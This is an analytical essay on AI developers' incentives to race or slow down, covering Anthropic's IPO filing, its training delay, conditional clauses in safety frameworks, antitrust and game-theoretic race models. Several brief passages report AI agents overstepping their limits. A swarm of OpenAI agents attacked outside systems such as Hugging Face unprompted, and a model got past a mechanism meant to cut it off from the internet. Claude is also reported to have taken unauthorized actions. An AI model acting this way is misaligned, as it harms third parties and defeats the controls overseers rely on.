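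The filing also lists catastrophe as a risk to the business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the filing, the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so other people would bear most of such a loss.

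Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. But an S-1 filing exists to inform investors, so its emphasis is a poor measure of what a company's managers care about. A long list of dangers also doesn't show that a company will act on them, since companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

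In Mowshowitz's reading, the filing presents using AI to build better AI as the core of Anthropic's business and as necessary to avoid losing to rivals. He also concludes that Anthropic was willing to accept outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a delay that did not depend on rivals. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but the essay does not quantify these losses.

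### How the shares moved after a delay

That announcement, on 30 November 2026, delayed training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. The company's shares rose, though they might have been expected to fall if investors punish restraint. They were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). They closed up 15.86% at $106.45, adding $190 billion to Anthropic's market value, according to a Korean market report, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026).

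Other news could have caused the rise, so it does not show that investors welcomed the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes rumours over the previous weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and a later Reuters report that the company had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in the cybersecurity companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 10% that day. Technology shares in general also rose, with Alphabet's gaining 7.4%.

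The timing raises further doubts. The delay was public by the time the market opened, but about half of the day's gain came after the early price Reuters reported. The shares had also risen about 11% on the previous trading day, before the announcement (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). Earlier that week they had fallen below the IPO price of $83, so some investors may have bought them because they looked cheap.

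Financial economists usually judge such a move by comparing it with the rest of the market and with the share's normal daily swings. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to establish what was normal. They also kept rising after the announcement, reaching a record $123.18 on 3 December amid further news about encryption, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

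Investors may not have learned much from the announcement. The S-1 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect a new model from theft, probably the same delay. Amodei also announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, far less than the 60 to 90 days he recommended for the industry. Investors who had feared a longer wait could have been relieved. Others might have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was unusually powerful, and so rewarded the company for its capability rather than its care.

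Reuters took the short wait as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors while they try to improve safety. But Anthropic would also have had reason to keep the wait short if it feared only its rivals. The price move is some evidence that investors don't always punish a delay, but it shows little else. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to study many delays at several companies, including delays long enough to lose them customers, and check whether investors later offered those companies worse terms.

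### Is short-termism the cause?

Google has kept releasing models quickly even though it can pay for AI out of the profits from its other businesses, especially advertising. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis described Google's pace of releases as still accelerating, and Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. If the need to raise money were the main cause of the race, Google should be under less pressure to release models quickly.

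This shows that a developer can move fast without depending on outside funding, but it does not rule out short-term financial pressure as a cause. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has shareholders who follow its progress in AI, and AI products could take business from its search engine. Google may also be responding to rivals that do need to impress investors, in which case the financial pressure on those rivals speeds up Google as well.

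Investors in AI companies take a long view, but they can still put short-term pressure on managers. 中财网 puts Anthropic's share price at about 39 times its annual sales per share, and buyers at that price can recover their money only from profits many years away. A price that depends on such distant profits can fall sharply after one disappointing quarter, because slower growth now may mean much lower profits later.

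More patience would not necessarily slow a race, because a patient firm also values a distant prize more. Suppose winning is worth 100 in ten years and racing costs 50 today. A firm with an annual discount factor of 0.9 values the prize at 35 now and stays out, while a firm with a factor of 0.97 values it at 74 and races.

Patience can also make a firm more afraid of losing its funding. In the earlier example, where only careful firms risked losing their investors, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 stayed careful up to a risk of 13%. The limit changes with patience as follows.

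| Discount factor | Highest risk of losing funding at which care survives |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 2% |

Up to a discount factor of about 0.77, patience helps sustain care because the firm gives more weight to its rival's retaliation. Beyond that point, more patience makes care harder to sustain. A very patient firm would accept a low income in every later round to stay in business, so even a small risk of losing its funding is enough to make it go fast.

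Impatience is most dangerous when speed could ruin the firm. Suppose going fast for one round earns an extra 2, draws no retaliation and has a probability q of destroying the firm. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 that expects to earn 3 in every later round values those rounds at 27 today, so it takes the risk only if q is below 2/27, or about 7%. A firm with a discount factor of 0.6 values the same rounds at 4.5 and accepts a risk of up to 44%. Longer horizons would therefore make firms more careful about disasters that could destroy them, but would give them no reason to count the harm to other people.

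### Companies designed to resist investors

Some developers have legal structures meant to let them put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation in 2025.

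This status legally protects directors who accept lower profits, but it does not require them to slow down. Under Delaware law, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors have wide discretion in how they balance profit against other interests. Shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if they think the directors have ignored this duty, but members of the public cannot. Directors of ordinary companies can also spend money on safety if they judge that it helps the business in the long run, so the legal change is smaller than it may appear.

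Anthropic's voting rules give it stronger protection. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company that the founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares but cannot replace the board.

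The protection depends on the commitment of the people who hold these votes. Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trustees seem better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. The founders and many employees also own ordinary shares, so they gain when the share price rises, even though their special voting shares carry no financial rights.

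A structure that protects managers from their current shareholders could also make it harder to attract new ones. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount its shares. A discount would make it more expensive to raise money by selling more shares.

OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows that investors and employees can force a board to reverse a decision without formally controlling it. A nonprofit board with no duty to maximise profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within days. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Fried, who argues that the board put investors at risk and achieved the opposite of its mission, since the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats and leading safety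 researchers later left. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but depended on people who could take their work and money elsewhere. Anthropic's trust could face the same difficulty if it tried to impose a slowdown that the staff opposed.

A public purpose can also be a reason to develop AI quickly. Amodei argues that a careful company can encourage others to adopt better safety practices, most effectively when it is in the lead, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Directors who accept this argument could support rapid development without pressure from investors.

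These structures matter most when a company can afford to use them. With the cash from its listing, Anthropic can delay a model for weeks without asking investors for more money. A slowdown long enough to reduce its growth would be harder to sustain, because the company would still have to pay for computing power and might need investors' approval again.

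## What developers have done when asked to slow down

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which the simplest game-theory models of a race do not predict. The heads of other leading developers have endorsed slowing down, but their first statements did not specify a speed, date or penalty. Several developers' written safety promises also reserve the right to do less if a rival does less.

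### Promises that depend on rivals

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to make its safeguards stricter as its models became more capable, and not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. But a footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to consider lower safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

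On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made its promises much more conditional. It separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it thought the whole industry should take, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this argument. In the model, the hazard depends on the most capable system, so a firm that slows down while an equally capable rival keeps racing does not reduce the danger.

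Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It loosened its promise because it expected rivals to continue without strong safeguards, whereas the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment responded to a move they had already seen.

Anthropic (2026) gave cost as another reason. It said it had introduced one set of safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, but that a single company might be unable to implement the stricter ones. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". It also complained that governments had moved slowly and that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. This fits the prediction that firms take cheap precautions unconditionally and decide on expensive ones based on what their rivals do. But a company that simply wanted fewer binding promises could have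 given the same reasons.

OpenAI added a clause on rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described that framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a broader condition. The table lists these alongside the current clauses in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has been in force since 8 July.

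| Developer | Situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon | It delays as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic | It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | It matches or exceeds their risk reduction, and delays if necessary |
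| Anthropic | A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | It makes a significant effort to match the safeguard, but need not delay |
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its own requirements |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | It may not adopt some of its own |

### The clauses as strategies

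OpenAI's clause resembles tit for tat, but with a limit on retaliation. Before it relaxes a requirement, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Two developers that both kept to these conditions could not lower each other's safeguards step by step, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. Both could still lower their safeguards towards those of a third developer that had no such rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

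The limit also makes the clause a weak deterrent. An adjustment that barely changes the overall risk might save OpenAI some time or money, but it would seldom hurt the other company much. In the prisoner's dilemma, the clause raises the payoff of a careful player whose rival goes fast, but does little to lower the rival's payoff.

Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads is close to the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader above the safety threshold eventually pauses and lets its rival catch up. Under the pacing strategy, both firms then keep a safe pace, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay ends when it loses its lead. In the earlier worked example, letting the rival catch up left the leader slightly worse off than racing from the start if both firms then raced, but better off if both then paced. A profit-maximising firm would therefore keep this promise only if it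 saw a reasonable chance that both firms would pace afterwards.

Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals could supply that restraint, but its condition is hard to meet. A tit-for-tat player starts out careful, whereas Anthropic commits to matching rivals only once it has strong evidence that all the relevant ones are careful. If there were four such rivals, and each had an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four did so would be only 41%. Two developers that relied on this rule alone could also wait indefinitely for each other to go first. Anthropic tries to avoid this by taking some measures unconditionally and by publishing reports on the risks of its models, which rivals can evaluate.

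These clauses have begun to matter. Anthropic defines a highly capable model by its threshold for automated research, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused by AI itself. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced in the autumn that it had met the threshold. But Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead, since Epoch AI reported in mid-November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capability index.

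### The September proposal

Two events in the late summer of 2026 made slowing down a practical question. In the first, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) describes the second, in which Anthropic stopped part of its own training. Anthropic had said earlier that it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. The pause came before any of the pledges below and did not depend on a rival's actions. A firm that stops after its own system misbehaves is responding to private risk, as models would predict if they assume that setbacks fall on the careless developer.

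Staff were also asking for a slowdown. According to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a statement asking the United States to help pace development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing ability to build its successors had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer, and a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

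Amodei proposed three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like that of employees check safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and training methods | Each company |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | The industry, with government support |
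| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it | Governments |

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Embedded evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of openness makes secret racing less attractive. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

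In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried him. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research on existing models could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, the safety threshold keeps rising during a slowdown, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. A pause would achieve much less if safety researchers had nothing useful to study.

### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed

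Three rivals answered on the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes this as the four biggest labs endorsing a slower pace, which overstates what they wrote.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the developer formerly called xAI, quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right", without specifying which of its proposals he meant. Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted the central claim: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path, but that "the details need working through".

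All three statements support slowing down in principle, but none includes a date, a maximum speed, a promise to admit evaluators or a consequence for companies that don't comply. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, but delaying a public offering does not commit the company to slower development.

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it neither changes the sender's payoff nor binds the sender. Cheap talk changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can help in a stag hunt by making players more confident that the others will be careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example of the middle range, a leader needed to see only about a 17% chance that its rival would pace before pacing itself. The September statements could have raised beliefs to that level, so they may have helped. Their effect depends on whether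 the companies' later conduct made the statements more believable.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreed to

These companies share one commitment with Anthropic, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Musk, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the heads of Meta and Nvidia signed it. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the accord recommends that developers have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, test alignment and block cyberattacks. It also recommends that a dedicated team run these controls, an outside auditor verify them, and an independent board committee oversee the work.

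These recommendations concern how developers check their systems, and none limits speed. Several were already standard practice at the companies that signed. Deutscher notes that such controls can fail, as when the model behind the Hugging Face breach got past a mechanism meant to cut it off from the internet.

President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei called it only a start, while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which will give them a chance to notice who falls short. But the accord is voluntary and includes no agreed way to punish anyone who does.

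OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a firmer rule, based on two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This rule could force a delay, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, with oversight from a board committee, and the framework's clause on rivals may change what the rule requires.

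Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. This requirement makes developers' promises easier to check, but still lets them decide how fast to develop AI.

OpenAI's conduct in the same week was mixed. Basu recounts that the company announced a range of more autonomous products on the day of the accord. The *New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks by its models. If the report is correct, the company favoured speed while the danger still seemed hypothetical. This fits the confidence loop, in which developers keep going until something fails.

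### The November delay

Anthropic took more specific steps after September than any other developer. It began working with embedded evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October the company promised a policy framework on the pace of research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

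He wanted the time to protect the new model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. No incident had forced the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Constantin reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads.

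Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Recent trends suggest roughly how much AI improves in that time. METR found in November that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing by about 30% every six weeks. The best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points every six weeks. By comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the previous record by 5 points.

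The delay will set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research has continued and will recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

None of Anthropic's written conditional promises clearly required the delay, because the company did not have a clear lead and could not easily show that every rival was careful. Since April 2026, its policy has stated that it may also pause in other cases.

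That is evidence against the prisoner's dilemma as a complete description of the race, since a player in that game never gains by being careful alone. It also fits poorly with Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that, among equally advanced firms, one firm's restraint lowers its profit without reducing the danger. Two factors missing from those models could explain it. Theft or a badly aligned model would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, so it bears part of the risk itself. Anthropic may also care about harm to outsiders or hope to set an example, as Amodei says it does.

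A lab that slows down to set an example succeeds only if other labs follow. In Gan's model, the other labs may slow down too or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. As of 5 December, it was too early to tell whether Anthropic's rivals would slow down or speed up.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve later models. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. He has also asked for a law requiring all developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

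Such a wait slows a developer more when the new model is more useful. Staff can keep working with the old model, so the developer loses only the extra speed the new one would provide. The table shows the resulting delay to later research.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
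| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 times | 10.5 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |

If each model speeds up research only a little, a 14-day wait barely slows Anthropic. The wait causes a longer delay as models speed up research more, which is when recursive self-improvement would be most dangerous. But the delay can never exceed the wait itself, so even a 90-day wait would not stop a developer that was willing to accept it for each generation. The wait is most useful if researchers spend it studying the new model and can extend it when they find something wrong.

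Rivalry may explain why the voluntary wait is short. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead if new models greatly accelerated research, but if every company had to wait, their relative positions would stay roughly the same. This fits the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that firms will ask for common rules stricter than those they adopt alone. Amodei would also let government agencies block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities had outpaced their safety measures.

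### Releases after the pledges

Developers did not slow their releases of new models in the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 58 days after Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed within about a week. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks by Artificial Analysis's count. On 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind attributed part of Gemini's recent gains to self-improvement. On the surface, this is what the racing equilibrium predicts.

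The releases are weaker evidence than they seem, because developers spend months preparing and training a large model, and much of the work on these systems probably took place before 12 September. METR's measurement has the same limitation, since it describes models that companies had already built. A company that began to slow down in mid-September could still have released several models in October and November.

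We cannot judge whether a pledge made in September was sincere from training decisions made in the spring, but the companies decided on each release after the pledge and could have held the models back. By going ahead, they showed that their endorsements did not yet extend to withholding finished products. Anthropic later did withhold some. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development.

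Releasing a model does not in itself break Amodei's proposal, either. He defines pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models and letting outsiders confirm it, and says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. This definition is flexible enough that a developer could release models in quick succession and still be pacing if its safety work is good enough, which only people with inside access can judge.

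Better evidence would be when companies start large training runs, what share of their computing power they give to safety, and how soon they use new models in research. Embedded evaluators could report all three, but they would need fuller access than METR had in its October assessment, when Anthropic dropped a planned check on the split between safety and capability work. Without such reports, outsiders will have to wait for the first models begun after the pledges, which should appear in 2027.

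### What antitrust law prevents

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival labs agreed not to train a more capable model before a certain date, their customers would get worse products than they would under competition, as happens when a cartel restricts output.

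A good motive may not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers might argue that their case is different because the potential harm is far greater, but testing that argument would risk a long and expensive lawsuit.

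Even a public offer to slow down if others do could attract antitrust scrutiny. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, which had used a call with investors to offer its rival an end to their price war. A conditional promise about safety is easier to defend than one about prices, but the case shows that competitors cannot always announce conditional strategies as freely as players in a repeated-game model can.

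Governments can remove much of this obstacle. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. Companies also have more freedom to share safety research and set technical standards than to agree on a date or a speed.

Antitrust law therefore helps explain why the companies have no joint speed limit. It still allows a developer to slow down alone, admit evaluators or adopt its own waiting period, as Anthropic did. Companies may also watch one another and independently choose to go slowly. The pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold without a contract, as long as firms expect that speeding up will provoke the others.

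### Protection of incumbents and publicity

On the night the first essay appeared, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes its rules to suit itself. Evaluators, audits and risk assessments cost a large company a small share of its revenue, but could keep a small company out of the market.

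Some of Amodei's proposals fit this account badly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. An incumbent seeking only protection would more likely ask for one national standard and immunity for companies that met it. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs.

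Rules that protect incumbents could still make the race safer. In Gan's model, catastrophe is less likely when fewer labs compete. With fewer labs, however, customers would face higher prices and less choice. A selfish motive is therefore a reason to examine a proposal's details, but it does not show that the proposal would fail.

Another suspicion is that companies talk about safety to impress investors and the public before they sell shares. The first essay came two months before Anthropic's listing. But the delay is a real sacrifice, and Amodei announced it eleven days after trading began, too late to help sell shares in the offering. Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's listing is harder to interpret. Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it was not giving up the money it needed to compete.

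Critics in the safety community think Anthropic has done too little. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Some researchers who have broken with the company argue that it pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

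Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the "race to the top", Amodei's strategy of leading the field so that others copy Anthropic's safety practices. Rivals do seem to copy some of them. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Amodei says competitors take an interest in a practice once job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. But rivals also respond to Anthropic's speed. If its safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them does not make up for the faster race.

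### China's position

Amodei limits his own proposal to what the American lead allows. He argues that if companies in democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese developers, projects that had not slowed would overtake them. If the lead is six months, one six-week delay uses up about a quarter of it, and four use up nearly all of it unless Chinese developers also slow down. A single pause is therefore easier to reconcile with his argument than a permanently slower pace.

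Chinese developers also have a reason to object to the plan, which may look to them like being asked to stay behind. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on exports to China, and he supports three bills to tighten chip controls. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the trailing state joins a moratorium only when it fears catastrophe far more than the leader must to join. Stafford and Trager conclude that a leader can keep a laggard out of a race by continuing to share other technology with it, whereas export controls withhold technology.

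Fudan University, in Shanghai, has published an account of a proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to pause together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. The argument is that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. This extends to countries the reasoning that Anthropic gives for its conditional promises. Amodei, by contrast, would have democratic countries start first, slowing only as far as their lead allows.

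Berkowitz wrote in September that no one in China was having a similar change of heart about speed. The United States and China have started to cooperate on a smaller matter. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents. It could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it does not slow either down.

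## Where the incentive problem lies

Developers kept releasing more capable models in the autumn of 2026, although the heads of several had agreed that the field should slow down. Researchers explain this kind of behaviour in at least six ways.

| Diagnosis | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Speed pays more whatever rivals do, yet every developer prefers mutual care to mutual speed | All go fast, as in a prisoner's dilemma |
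| Distrust | Care pays more if rivals are careful and speed pays more if they are not, and developers doubt their rivals | All go fast, though each would slow down if sure of the others, as in a stag hunt |
| Impatience | Speed pays now and its costs come later, and developers give later costs little weight | Developers take risks they would refuse if they valued the future more |
| Harm to outsiders | Developers keep much of the profit from speed, while other people bear most of the harm | Developers accept more danger than is good for everyone together |
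| Rewards for capability | Customers and investors pay for progress they can see, and cannot see whether a system is safe | Capability pays in every round and safety does not |
| Misjudgement | Developers underestimate the danger or overestimate the prize | They race although it is against their own interests |

The remedy depends on the explanation. A way to verify restraint would help developers that race only because they distrust each other, but it would not restrain a company that has no rivals and ignores the harm it causes.

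### When speed pays whatever the rival does

Rivalry is the most familiar explanation. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called agreements to restrain superintelligence extremely unstable because either side could easily break out and win a decisive advantage. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues against this passage.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when this reasoning holds. In their model, each of two countries either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates and puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c.

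Against a baseline rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the value of that extra chance exceeds the cost:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger, the game is a stag hunt. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the extra chance is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. A country's average payoffs are then as follows.

| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
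|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates and its rival does not | 66 | 46 |
| Its rival accelerates and it does not | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

At c = 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. At c = 30, a country does best to match its rival.

With the same numbers, a country that keeps to the baseline gives up 16 whatever its rival does, and it avoids the cost c only if its rival also holds back. Restraint is therefore worthwhile when the country thinks the probability of its rival holding back is at least 16/c. This threshold is 10% at c = 160, 53% at c = 30, 80% at c = 20 and 100% at c = 16. When c is below 16, no amount of trust is enough, and the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

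The main objection to the rivalry diagnosis is that c may be far above the threshold if AGI could kill everyone. Defenders of the diagnosis can reply that leaders act on the cost they perceive, and that leaders who expect a decisive prize also put A − B very high. The model also makes it look as if countries give up little by holding back. It assumes that two countries that keep to the baseline still get AGI, with no added danger, and that acceleration does not bring it any sooner.

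*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* more broadly describes a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off if all cooperated, but each thinks it should defect given what it expects the others to do. If one company cuts safety work to move up in the race, the others fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs, until winning is barely worth anything. This definition of a collective action problem covers both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so it leaves open whether trust alone would solve the problem.

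### Would trust be enough?

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows that where the incentive problem lies depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Each of two players decides whether to start recursive self-improvement, which brings that player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to both. If the risks add up, two projects do expected damage 2r to each player. If either all projects are dangerous or none are, the second adds no expected damage. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably in between, so the middle column applies the same payoffs to a second project that adds half as much damage as the first.

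| Damage r | Risks add up | Second project adds half | Second project adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Both start, and both gain |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

The last column never contains a prisoner's dilemma. If starting alone is worth the risk, then starting together is too, because the second project adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues also assume that a second racer adds no danger, yet they find a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, careful countries still get AGI, so mutual acceleration gains them nothing, whereas Conitzer's players give up the benefit if they refrain.

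*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the leaders of the race already believe enough to be in a stag hunt. Let W be the value of winning with a safe superintelligence, D the size of the loss if the winner loses control, and q the chance of that. If neither side builds, both get 0. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, so a side prefers to pause alongside its rival when

q > W/(W + D)

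If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay uses this to answer the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that mutual restraint would need a chance of doom well above 50%. Amodei and Musk have both put that chance at 10% or more.

Crossing the threshold makes an agreement possible but not easy. The essay assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good, so a side that pauses gives up (1 − q)W whatever its rival does, but avoids qD only if its rival pauses too. If D is nine times W and q is just above 10%, a side must be almost certain that its rival will pause for pausing to be worthwhile. The required confidence falls to 44% when q is 20%, and to 11% when q is 50%.

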